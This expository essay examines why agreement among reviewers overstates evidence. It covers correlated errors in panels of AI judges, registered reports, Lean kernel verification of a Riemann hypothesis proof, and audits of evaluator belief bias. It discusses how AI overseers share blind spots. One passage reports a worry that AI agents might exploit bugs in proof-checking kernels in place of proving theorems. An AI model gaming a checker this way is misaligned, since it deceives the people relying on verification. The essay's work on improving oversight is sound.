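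Accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so a fair measure of similarity has to allow for that. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed this one:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is how often two models would choose the same option, based on the probabilities each assigns to the options. Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree if they spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. Two models that are each right on 90% of four-option questions would agree 81.3% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 90% of the time, their similarity is (90 − 81.3) ÷ (100 − 81.3), or about 0.46. A score of 0 means they agree no more than chance.

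Goel and colleagues had nine models judge written answers from 39 models without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after allowing for the accuracy of the model it was marking. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%. Goel and colleagues note that they have shown only a correlation, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without also making it less capable.

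### Nine votes that count as two

More recent papers have calculated the effective number for panels of AI judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli estimated that nine independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%.

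When all nine models gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges would have been unanimous and wrong about 0.02% of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step slightly increased the correlation. However, "wrong" here means disagreeing with the majority of 100 people, who were themselves divided on many of these items.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested newer models on choosing the better of two responses. The table shows three of their panels on the same 400 pairs. The "leading three" are GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The mixed panel adds three Gemini models and the five small models.

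| Panel | Average error correlation | Effective number | Average judge right | Majority right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five small models | 0.20 | 2.8 | 66% | 70.5% |
| Leading three | 0.56 | 1.4 | 92% | 93.3% |
| Mixed panel of eleven | 0.19 | 3.8 | 78% | 91.5% |

The effective number indicates how much a second or third opinion adds, but not how accurate the first one is. The three leading models had the lowest effective number but the most accurate majority, so a team that chose its panel by effective number alone would pick the five small models instead and get many more wrong verdicts.

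The correlation of 0.56 may also be too high. If the answer key is wrong about a pair, every judge who gets that pair right appears to make the same mistake. Suppose three judges make independent errors and are each right 95% of the time, but 3% of the answers in the key are wrong. They would score about 92%, like the leading three, and their recorded errors would have a correlation of 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that deliberately mislabelling up to 10% of pairs barely changed the correlation for a panel of small models. But those models make so many real mistakes that errors in the key affect the correlation less.

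None of these experiments involved reviewing research papers, and none measured what the judges believed beforehand. They show that models often fail together. Shared beliefs would produce this pattern, but so would other kinds of shared weakness.

### When a second model is worth asking

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had models check one another's answers on nine tasks, including school mathematics, Sudoku and factual questions. They measured the benefit as the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all answers. If 60% of a model's answers are right, and 75% of the ones the checker accepts are right, the gain is 15 percentage points.

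Models gained least from checking their own answers, more from a checker in the same family (models of different sizes from one developer, for example), and most from a checker in another family. The more a checker's own solutions resembled the ones it was checking, the more wrong answers it accepted. Stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to accept wrong answers from themselves or their family, but were better at checking answers from other families. Self-checking may have helped so little partly because some models already check their work as they write. Checking helped most on mathematics and logic puzzles. On factual questions, a checker that lacks the relevant knowledge has little basis for judging an answer.

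Other evidence on whether models from different families share fewer errors is mixed. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check labels for online shopping data, found an error correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. Kohli found a much smaller difference. Among the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, those from different developers were about as correlated as those from the same developer.

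These findings are compatible if models from different families have many mistakes in common. Using a reviewer from another family avoids the extra mistakes shared within a family, but not the ones that nearly all models make. It is still worthwhile, since it takes little effort and models judge their own work poorly. In *SynthAVE*, the 21 judges were equivalent to only 2.6 independent ones, but together they did better than any single judge.

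### Why several models may approve the same draft

If a team asks several models to review its draft and they all approve it, the models may agree because they share training text, because one copied another, or because they have adopted the team's own views. Each cause needs a different remedy.

If the models learned the same claims from the same books and websites, they may all be inclined to accept a conclusion before reading the argument. Starting a new conversation won't change that, and switching brands may not help much. The team could instead test models on drafts with known faults and choose reviewers that miss different ones. It could also give each reviewer a different job, such as rerunning the statistics or reading the cited papers. Giving reviewers different material can help even when they all use the same model. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) combined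 three classifiers that used one model with different examples or context. Their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time, one percentage point more than the best single classifier, though their errors overlapped heavily.

Copying is easier to prevent. If a second model sees the first one's report, it may only repeat the first one's verdict, much as outnumbered members of the debate panels switched to the majority's verdict. Suppose each of four reviewers copies the first reviewer's verdict 60% of the time and otherwise judges independently. If all five are equally accurate, each copier's errors have a correlation of 0.6 with the first reviewer's and 0.36 with another copier's. The average across all pairs is about 0.46, so the five are worth about 1.8 independent reviewers. The team should collect every verdict before showing any reviewer what the others wrote. A model that combines the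 reports into a summary shouldn't count as another reviewer.

An assistant can also pick up its user's views without retraining. Many systems add saved memories, past conversations and project files to the user's request, according to The Scholarly Kitchen. Staiman and Zhou describe a study that collected two weeks of interactions from 38 people and tested five models with and without such context. Context often made the models agree with the user more. A condensed profile of the user had the largest effect for three of the five models, while one model showed no significant change.

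Models from several companies can share a bias that none of them learned in training, because the team gave them all the same project notes. To detect this, the team can run the same review with and without this shared memory and see whether the verdict changes or only the tone. It should also check whether the memory records an earlier guess as fact. Web search is only a partial safeguard, because an assistant may search in the user's terms and rank sources that support the user's view first.

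A reader who commented on the article argued that these biases can't be a problem if the members of a team start with different beliefs from one another. This is partly right, because the members would probably notice when their assistants gave conflicting reviews. But if each assistant only repeats its user's opinion, the team learns nothing that its members couldn't have told one another.

### When agreement means more

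Reviewers who always find the truth will always agree, so agreement by itself is no sign of a problem. The concern is shared mistakes, which is why Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong. One reviewer who is right 99% of the time is more accurate than the majority vote of five independent reviewers who are each right 70% of the time, so a team that has one excellent reviewer shouldn't replace it with several mediocre ones for variety.

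Agreement between people with opposed beliefs is more informative than agreement between people who share them. In the syllogism experiments, acceptance had a likelihood ratio of about 1.25 when students believed the conclusion and 5.6 when they doubted it. If students' mistakes are otherwise independent, the ratios for several students multiply. The table shows what unanimous acceptance would then mean if half the arguments are valid:

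| Who accepts the argument | Combined likelihood ratio | Chance that it is valid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two believers | 1.6 | 61% |
| Five believers | 3.1 | 76% |
| One doubter | 5.6 | 85% |
| One believer and one doubter | 7.0 | 88% |
| Two doubters | 31 | 97% |

Acceptance by five believers is weaker evidence than acceptance by one doubter. When a believer and a doubter both accept a paper, most of the evidence comes from the doubter, and acceptance by two doubters would be far stronger evidence. But two doubters would both accept only 31% of the valid arguments, compared with 50% for the opposed pair, so a journal that used only doubters would turn away many good papers. The journal would also need to know each paper's conclusion before choosing reviewers, because someone who doubts that a treatment works will readily believe a paper saying that it doesn't. An opposed pair includes a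 doubter whichever way the result comes out.

Referees may not behave like these students, and opponents can make the same mistakes about things they don't disagree on. If a parapsychologist and a sceptic both approve the randomisation in an experiment on telepathy, their disagreement about telepathy makes it less likely that either approved it just because they liked the result. But they may have learned the same faulty method of randomising, and if the experimenter invented the data, both have read the same false data.

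## Review with the conclusion withheld, and proofs checked by computer

An editor who wants reviewers with opposed beliefs first has to find out what they believe. It may be easier to ask for their verdict before anyone knows the conclusion, so that there is nothing yet to agree with. Some journals do this for experiments. Mathematicians can also have a computer program check every step of a proof, using rules that don't depend on whether the theorem is plausible.

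### Accepting a study before it has results

A registered report is a research paper that a journal accepts before the researchers collect their data. Chambers and Tzavella (2022), in *The past, present, and future of Registered Reports*, describe the procedure:

1. The researchers submit their question, hypotheses, methods and plan for analysing the data.
2. Reviewers assess the plan, and the researchers revise it. This is Stage 1.
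3. If the plan is good enough, the journal promises to publish the study whether or not the results support the hypotheses.
4. The researchers usually deposit the approved plan in a repository, then run the study.
5. They submit the finished paper, with any unplanned analyses labelled. At Stage 2, reviewers check that the researchers followed the plan and that the evidence justifies the conclusions. They can't reopen the debate about the method, and the editor can't reject the paper because of its results.

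Reviewers at Stage 1 can't mark a method down for producing an unwelcome result, because there are no results yet. In 1966 the psychologist Robert Rosenthal proposed judging studies on their procedures alone. The *European Journal of Parapsychology* was the first journal to publish registered reports, which it did for 17 years from 1976, in a field where few referees are neutral. Mainstream psychology journals followed in 2013, and nearly 300 journals offered the format by the time Chambers and Tzavella wrote.

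In a variant called results-blind review, the researchers have already finished the study, but the reviewers don't see the results until they have judged the rest of the paper. This avoids a delay of several months before the research can start. But reviewers can no longer improve the experiment, and the researchers may already have tried several analyses and kept the one they liked.

Withholding results could also make some reviewers less careful. In Mahoney's experiment, 36% of the referees who saw no results noticed the impossible number of children, compared with 71% of those who saw results they disliked. With 14 referees in each group, this is weak evidence, but hiding the results does remove a reason for hostile scrutiny as well as for leniency.

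### Fewer confirmed hypotheses

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 randomly chosen ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

Scheel and colleagues suggest that registered reports have less publication bias, fewer false positives, or both. Researchers can produce false positives by trying many analyses until one gives a positive result. Publication bias alone would have to be extreme to explain the whole gap. If ordinary studies also came out positive 44% of the time, negative studies would have to be about one-thirtieth as likely to be published as positive ones for 96% of published results to be positive.

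Some of the gap may have nothing to do with bias. Chambers and Tzavella point out that researchers who are sure of publication may test riskier hypotheses, and that the format may attract researchers who were already careful. Many registered reports are also replications, which might be more likely to fail. But *Positive result rates in psychology* gives preliminary figures from Scheel in which 54% of the registered reports that weren't replications had positive results, compared with 36% of those that were. Replications therefore explain only a small part of the gap.

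O'Mahony (2023) later found a smaller difference in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*. He matched each of 170 registered reports with two ordinary papers and counted all their hypotheses, not just the first. On average, the results at least partly supported 46% of the hypotheses in a registered report and 78% of those in an ordinary paper. O'Mahony concluded that the format seems to be working as intended, but that further research is needed to show whether it causes the difference.

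Neither comparison shows how much referees' beliefs matter. Researchers often don't submit disappointing results to journals, and referees may simply prefer positive results, as in the orthopaedic trial.

### Whether the studies are better

The evidence suggests that journals published more negative results through registered reports without accepting worse studies. Worse studies could have explained the increase, since a sloppy experiment often misses a real effect. In an experiment by Soderberg and colleagues, 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports and 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability*, a review article, says they rated eight of 19 qualities before learning the results. The registered reports did much better on rigour and overall quality, and about the same on novelty and creativity.

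Half the pairs of papers shared a lead author or a journal, which makes it less likely that registered reports merely attracted better researchers. The raters were only partially blinded, so some may have recognised the registered reports and favoured them. However, the results held among raters who said they were neutral or sceptical about the format.

O'Mahony also checked a small sample for hypotheses that researchers had changed after seeing the data. He found no sign of this in 12 registered reports but some in 12 ordinary papers, even though the plans for those papers had also been registered in advance. One possible reason is that Stage 2 reviewers compare the finished paper with the plan, a check that ordinary papers may not get.

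### What reviewers can still guess

Stage 1 reviewers don't know the result, but they know which result the researchers expect, because the plan states the hypotheses. A reviewer who believes a hypothesis may approve a test that is too easy to pass. Testing two theories that predict different results can reduce this risk, because a reviewer who favours one still has a reason to want a fair test. O'Mahony found competing hypotheses in only about 8% of papers, whether or not they were registered reports.

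Reviewers also need to check the conclusions at Stage 2, when they already know the results. Chambers, who edits registered reports at three journals, says that none of the three had rejected one at that stage. Reviewers can still insist on changes, but passing Stage 2 is very weak evidence that a paper's conclusions follow from its results.

Good plans deal with part of this problem by stating what each possible result would mean. Reviewers can judge the step from results to conclusions before they know which result to hope for. In Mahoney's invented experiment, for example, the researchers might plan to conclude that prizes can reduce interest if prizewinners later play with the puzzles less than other children do. A reviewer could object that the prizewinners might only be tired of puzzles, and could ask for a second measure. But Chambers and Tzavella report that many registered reports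 are too vague even to show exactly what the hypotheses are.

Sometimes a Stage 2 reviewer looks again because a result is unwelcome and finds a real flaw that everyone missed at Stage 1. The reviewer should report it, but the paper will normally still be published, with the flaw discussed as a limitation. This rule prevents reviewers from inventing objections to results they dislike, but it also means that some studies are published despite known flaws.

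### Arguments that give their conclusions away

Results-blind review works because nobody can calculate an experiment's result from its methods section. But hiding the last line of a pupil's mathematics solution from an AI marker would achieve little if the marker solves the problem first, as Sun and colleagues' markers often did. A marker that fills in missing steps can also still do so without seeing how the solution ends.

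Few studies seem to have directly tested hiding the answer from AI graders. The closest evidence comes from the ScalePRM study, in which models that scored solution steps learned slightly better from checks made without the correct answer. The study withheld the correct answer but not the solution's own answer, so it shows only that giving a checker the correct answer can make its checks less useful for training. A proper test would remove the answer from both sound and flawed solutions and measure whether the grader then told them apart better, using problems too hard for the grader to solve alone.

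Withholding the conclusion of a philosophical argument may not work, because reviewers may be able to infer it from the premises. Anyone who reads Zeno's premises about a runner who must first cover half the distance, then half of what remains, can see that the conclusion will be that the runner never finishes. An editor could instead replace the key terms with made-up words, as researchers do with syllogisms, and ask reviewers whether the conclusion follows. That would keep their beliefs from influencing their judgments of validity. But philosophers more often disagree about whether the premises are true, and reviewers can't judge that without knowing what the terms mean.

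A reviewer of theoretical work can be asked to assess each premise separately, or to say which one they would give up if the conclusion turned out to be false. These requests make it harder to approve the argument without reading it, but they don't stop the reviewer from finding a premise plausible because of the conclusion it supports.

### A theorem that most mathematicians already believed

The Riemann hypothesis is the claim that the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed, equals zero only at certain known points and at points on one particular line. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859. According to slides from ICTS, an Indian research institute, he called it "very probable" and said that he had put aside the search for a proof after a few vain attempts. By 2026 most mathematicians believed it, and computers had confirmed it for trillions of zeros.

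Claimed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis appear every year, and almost all are wrong, as Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. They all have the same conclusion, so its plausibility can't distinguish a good proof from a bad one. A referee who approved every claimed proof because they were sure the hypothesis is true would approve good and bad proofs at the same rate, so their approval would have a likelihood ratio of exactly 1.

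On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis found with the company's AI model, Claude. He released a four-page note with it but no conventional paper. The proof was about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, so no referee could have read it all. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct.

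### What the kernel checks

In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one checked, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Proofs in journals leave out most of the steps this requires because readers can supply them.

In Lean, a small program called the kernel takes a statement and a complete proof, and tests whether each step follows from the rules of logic, a definition, an accepted axiom or something already proved. An AI model may find the proof by any method, including guesswork, because the kernel will reject a bad guess.

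The kernel would reject the proof that used ten examples to show that n³ − n is always divisible by 3, because the rule for proving something about every n requires an argument that works for any n. It would also reject a pupil's subtraction done "internally". A formal version of Kempe's proof would have failed at the double colour swap, because he would have had to prove that the second swap was still safe after the first.

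A proof can still assume what it is supposed to prove. Lean lets people add axioms, so anyone could declare the Riemann hypothesis to be one. Checkers therefore list every axiom that a theorem depends on. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge's main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms.

Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, also compiled all 175,187 files and ran each one through the kernel again. A second, independently written kernel checked the 1,484,729 definitions and results that the theorems depend on. Neither check found an error. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a rewritten version of only 76,000 lines, and six kernels accepted it.

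Rubinstein ran the first set of checks with Claude Code, an AI agent from the company whose model had found the proof. The agent only operated the checking programs, and dozens of other people compiled the same code. Its use would be a serious weakness if it had been asked for its opinion of the proof.

### Mistakes in the checker

Kernels have bugs, like other software. In 2026, AI models became good at finding bugs, including some that could have let Lean accept a false proof. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a worry that AI agents might exploit such a bug instead of doing the work, although Breitner had not seen one try without being asked.

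The usual precaution is to run several kernels by different programmers, in the hope that they don't share a bug. This has the same weakness as asking several reviewers, who may all make the same mistake. Breitner therefore supervised Claude in writing a kernel called con-leche, along with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem, provided the version of set theory used in that proof is consistent. De Moura (2026) says in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that bugs could still enter through the software that turns con-leche into a working program. To guard against that, Breitner produced another version in a different programming language.

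This is somewhat circular, since Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is reliable. But a false proof of the Riemann hypothesis could get through only if several separately written programs failed on the same step.

### Whether it is the right theorem

A kernel can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but people have to check that the statement means what they think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. The obvious translation into Lean is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

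People would soon notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the false statement. A mistake that made the theorem easier would be more dangerous. If the formal statement covered only exponents that are multiples of 4, a case that can be proved with Fermat's own methods, the kernel would rightly accept a proof, and readers might think it had verified the whole theorem.

Something similar can happen without any error in the code. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, of which 290 came with Lean code, by Xena's count. The code for about 38 of those didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never said the code proved more, but a reader who sees that a paper comes with checked code could easily assume that the check covers its main claim.

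*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reproduces the short formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. In words, if the zeta function equals zero at a complex number s (a number with a real and an imaginary part), and s is neither 1 nor −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, then the real part of s is ½.

Someone checking this statement has to know that Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so the excluded points are −2, −4, −6 and so on, which are the known exceptions. If the numbers started at 1, the list would begin at −4, and the zero at −2 would make the statement false. The statement also excludes 1 because the zeta function has no ordinary value there, but Lean's definition has to give it one.

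Nobody could have adjusted this statement to suit the proof, because it was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it more than a year earlier, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof on four grounds:

| What has to be true | How they established it |
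| --- | --- |
| The formal statement means the Riemann hypothesis | Experts had examined Mathlib's definition |
| The code compiles | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| The code proves that statement and not another | Two programs compared it with a separate file containing only the statement |
| The proof is valid | Several kernels checked the exported proof |

Only the first of these depends on human judgment. Here that meant reading a short definition and the library definitions behind it, but it is much harder for other theorems. The AI company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra. The theorem's statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

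In that case, according to Xena, the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom proved it. This is reasonable, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false and so unprovable. But the argument works only for someone who already believes that the real theorem is true. Prior belief can therefore influence people's judgment of what the kernel has proved, even though it has no influence on the kernel itself.

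Belief in the conclusion may also cause trouble for anyone explaining the proof. Rubinstein is writing a guide to it with the help of three AI systems. The draft of 22 November is 265 pages long and reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen further hypotheses, none of which it fully proves. Its readers will know that the conclusion is true, so they could easily accept a faulty explanation of a step that is correct in the Lean code.

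### Why experiments have no kernel

A computer can check part of an empirical paper. Anyone with the data and analysis code can run the code and see whether it produces the published numbers. Chambers and Tzavella cite a study of 35 registered reports in psychology with open data and code, which could reproduce the results of 57% of them. An earlier analysis of ordinary papers could reproduce 31%.

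Even a perfect score would leave most of the argument unchecked. In Mahoney's invented experiment, a program could confirm that the prizewinning children spent less time on the puzzles afterwards. It couldn't confirm that somebody had timed them accurately, that the groups were alike at the start, or that time spent on puzzles is a good measure of interest. A psychologist can't simply agree to work from these premises, as a mathematician can with axioms, because they are claims about a particular experiment.

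The conclusion also goes further than the data. Results from a finite number of preschool children don't logically imply anything about children in general, so there is no proof for a kernel to check. Researchers could write a statistical rule for drawing the conclusion and have a program apply it. Registered reports come close to this by fixing the analysis in advance. But somebody still has to judge whether the rule suits the question, and that person may already have a view about prizes.

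## How to measure whether an evaluator checks arguments

Most research can't be verified by a proof checker, so people and AI models will keep judging arguments for conclusions they already have opinions about. To measure how much those opinions affect an evaluator's judgments, an auditor can first record what the evaluator thinks of each conclusion, then have it judge arguments of known quality for those conclusions.

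The audit has to vary both the quality of the argument and how believable its conclusion is, as Evans and colleagues did with syllogisms. The planted-fault tests of AI reviewers varied only the quality of the argument, and Mahoney varied only the result.

### Four versions of one study

An invented study of whether schools should open an hour later could have four versions. In the good version, a lottery decides which of 60 schools open later. Grades in those schools rise by more than chance would explain, and the write-up concludes that the later start improved them. In the flawed version, head teachers decide for themselves, so the schools that changed may also have had keener staff. The other two versions, one with the lottery and one without, report that grades fell and conclude that the later start did harm.

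A reviewer who thinks later starts help will believe the conclusions of two of these texts and doubt those of the other two. A reviewer who thinks later starts do harm will do the reverse. If both reviewers are lenient towards whichever conclusion they favour, the wording of the texts can't be the reason.

The instructions should tell reviewers to assume that the researchers did what they say they did, and then to judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion as strongly as the write-up claims. Otherwise a reviewer could defend a low mark for an unwelcome result by using Koehler's argument that the result itself suggests a hidden error.

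No reader should see two versions of the same study, because comparing them would reveal the fault. An AI model can read each version in a new conversation, but human readers have to divide the versions among themselves. An audit with 50 studies and 200 texts therefore needs at least four people with similar beliefs. At ten minutes a text, each of them would spend more than eight hours reading.

### Asking for the belief first

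Before showing the evaluator any argument for a conclusion, the auditor should ask it how likely the conclusion is to be true. A percentage is more useful than a yes or no because it lets the auditor separate out the conclusions that the evaluator has no strong view on.

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers questions on law, surgery and the invented language Lojban, each with two possible answers. The freelancers used a slider to show how likely they thought each answer was before seeing GPT-4's answer, after seeing it, and again after about 20 minutes of online research. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, and the freelancers finished at 73% or 74%, depending on the group, so they would have done about as well by copying it. Their research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. One who had accepted a wrong answer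 explained, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer."

Asking for a belief can also strengthen it, since people may not want to contradict what they have just said. The auditor can reduce this risk by asking some days before the person reads the argument, among questions on other subjects. With an AI model, the auditor should ask in a separate conversation, several times and in different words. If the stated belief is still in the conversation when the model reads the argument, the audit may measure the model's consistency with its earlier text.

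The test should also use the same settings the model has in ordinary work, including temperature, which controls how random its output is. In 168,000 trials with three models, Cacioli (2026, *LLMs as Signal Detectors*) found that changing the temperature altered both how well the models told correct answers from incorrect ones and how readily they expressed confidence.

### Building the flawed versions

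A flawed version should differ from the good one only in the fault. A model can write a flawed version in minutes, but meeting this standard is hard. Dycke and Gurevych had people check the edits that GPT-4o-mini made to break the logic of papers. The checkers judged 79% of the edits minimal, but they agreed only weakly on whether an edit damaged the paper's soundness (0.20, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). For example, adding the word "significant" could be read as a false statistical claim or as a harmless adjective.

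Flawed versions may also differ from good ones in ways unrelated to the reasoning. If adding an unsupported claim makes them longer, an evaluator can do well by rejecting long texts. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for such clues in five public sets of labelled examples. Simple programs that used only surface features reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels. The makers of one set had tried to remove length as a clue by ensuring that the better response was never longer than the worse one. As a result, the shorter response was the right choice in about 60% of pairs. An auditor can run the same kind of program on the audit's own texts and rewrite them if the program does better than chance.

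Harmless edits, such as changes to spelling or layout, show whether the evaluator is reacting to the fault or to any change. Suppose an evaluator accepts 92% of the good versions and 70% of the flawed ones. If it accepts only 75% of the good versions after a spelling change, most of the drop from 92% to 70% may have nothing to do with the faults.

An evaluator needs to pass both tests, because one that gives every text the same verdict would ignore spelling changes but also miss every fault. Chen, Chen and colleagues ran both tests on seven AI judges that assessed whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Human annotators had decided which edits changed the correct verdict. When the researchers set the judges' cut-offs so that about 94.5% of verdicts stayed the same after a harmless edit, only 31.9% of the verdicts that should have changed did so.

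A writer can overstate the claim that a method "may improve performance in this basin" by extending it to all basins, or by saying that the method "substantially and consistently" improves performance in that one. The judges were about 12 percentage points better at noticing the wider claims than the more confident ones. An audit that used only one kind of fault would have missed this difference.

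### A worked audit

Suppose an auditor tests an evaluator on 200 arguments and gets these invented results:

| Conclusion | Argument | Accepted | Rejected | Correct verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Believed | Good | 46 | 4 | 92% |
| Believed | Flawed | 35 | 15 | 30% |
| Doubted | Good | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| Doubted | Flawed | 6 | 44 | 88% |

The likelihood ratio of an acceptance is 46 ÷ 35, or about 1.3, for believed conclusions and 30 ÷ 6, or 5, for doubted ones. If half the arguments are good, an acceptance raises the chance that an argument is good to 57% when its conclusion is believed and 83% when it is doubted.

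The evaluator would score much higher on a badly chosen test. Belief and quality match when a good argument has a believed conclusion or a flawed one has a doubted conclusion, and the evaluator gets 90 of those 100 arguments right. It gets only 45 right in the other 100, where belief and quality clash. Good arguments tend to have true conclusions, so belief and quality will mostly match in arguments collected from ordinary work. If they matched in nine out of ten, the evaluator would score 85.5%. This also explains how the AI markers in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* could be right at least 90% of the time on the matching solutions and still pass so many solutions that had right answers but bad working.

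The evaluator may have made some of the 44 correct rejections in the last row because of the conclusion rather than the flaw in the argument, since it also rejected 20 good arguments with doubted conclusions. To check, the auditor can ask the evaluator to point to the fault. Suppose it names the planted fault in 25 of the 44 cases, and in 12 of its 15 correct rejections of arguments with believed conclusions. If only these count, it caught 50% of the faults in arguments for doubted conclusions and 24% in arguments for believed ones, instead of 88% and 30%.

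The auditor has to compare each answer with the planted fault. This is easier than checking an AI critic's complaints without knowing where the fault is. But an evaluator may find a real fault that the auditor overlooked, so the auditor should read unexpected complaints before marking them wrong, especially complaints about the supposedly good versions.

### Sensitivity and response bias

The evaluator in the example accepts arguments more often when it believes their conclusions. It may also be worse at telling good arguments from flawed ones in those cases. Signal detection theory separates these two effects. It assumes that each argument has some perceived strength. These strengths form two overlapping bell curves, one for good arguments and one for flawed arguments, and the average is higher for good arguments. The evaluator accepts every argument whose perceived strength is above some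 threshold.

Sensitivity is the distance between the two curves, and response bias is the position of the threshold. In the usual simple version, where both curves have the same width:

sensitivity = z(good accepted) − z(flawed accepted)

response bias = −½ × (z(good accepted) + z(flawed accepted))

Here z converts a percentage into the point on a standard bell curve that has that percentage of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(92%) is 1.405. A sensitivity of 0 means the evaluator can't tell the arguments apart. A negative response bias means it leans towards accepting, and a positive one means it leans towards rejecting. Since z is infinite at 0% and 100%, auditors usually add half an acceptance to each count and one argument to each total when an acceptance rate reaches either value.

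For the invented audit, the formulas give:

| Conclusion | z(good accepted) | z(flawed accepted) | Sensitivity | Response bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Believed | 1.405 | 0.524 | 0.88 | −0.96 |
| Doubted | 0.253 | −1.175 | 1.43 | 0.46 |

The evaluator is more lenient when it believes the conclusion, and it also seems less able to tell good arguments from flawed ones. Leniency alone would account for much of the drop in the likelihood ratio. If sensitivity stayed at 1.43 and response bias fell to −0.96, the evaluator would accept about 95% of good arguments and 60% of flawed ones, which would lower the ratio from 5 to 1.6.

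The gap between 90% and 45% accuracy also doesn't show that belief made the evaluator worse at reasoning. Rotello and Heit (2014), in *The neural correlates of belief bias*, use simple algebra to show that this gap always equals the difference between the two acceptance rates, provided the cells are the same size. Here the evaluator accepted 81% of arguments with believed conclusions and 36% of those with doubted ones, a difference of 45 points.

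An experiment on abstract syllogisms, whose conclusions were neither believable nor unbelievable, illustrates this. One group was told that 85% of the arguments were valid and another that 15% were, but the true figure was 50% for both. Treating the first group's arguments as "believed" and the second group's as "doubted" gives 74% accuracy on matching cases and 44% on clashing ones. The same caution applies to studies of AI models that compare accuracy in this way, including the one by Poddar and colleagues.

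Signal detection is also useful when an evaluator is too suspicious. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five AI models check restaurant recommendations against customers' requirements and reviews. Half the recommendations broke one requirement, and the models always had a review that showed this. They caught at least 99% of these errors on average and named the broken requirement 98% of the time.

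The researchers also varied how much detail the recommending system gave about its own checks. As the detail increased, the most susceptible model went from wrongly rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to 96%. Even if it caught every error, its rejections would then have a likelihood ratio of only 1.04. A model can name real faults accurately and still be nearly useless, so the audit needs good arguments as well as flawed ones. The two strongest models barely changed, so this effect does not hold for AI checkers in general.

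### Does belief only move the threshold?

For decades, psychologists compared how often people accept valid and invalid arguments. In the experiments by Evans and colleagues, the gap was 18 percentage points for believable conclusions and 46 for unbelievable ones. Most researchers took this to mean that people reason better about conclusions they don't believe.

In 2010 Dube, Rotello and Heit objected that a change of threshold can shrink the gap by itself. In the example above, moving only the threshold reduces the gap from 48 points to about 35. Dube and colleagues also had people rate their confidence in each verdict. These ratings let researchers work out how often people would accept valid and invalid arguments at stricter or looser thresholds, and plot one rate against the other. The points for believable and unbelievable conclusions fell along a single curve, so they concluded that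 belief changes the threshold but not sensitivity.

Klauer and Kellen disagreed, arguing that the relationship is a straight line when people answer only "valid" or "invalid", that the rival model fitted the data poorly, and that belief does more than change the threshold. They also pointed out that believable arguments might seem stronger whether or not they are valid, which would produce the same pattern as a lower threshold.

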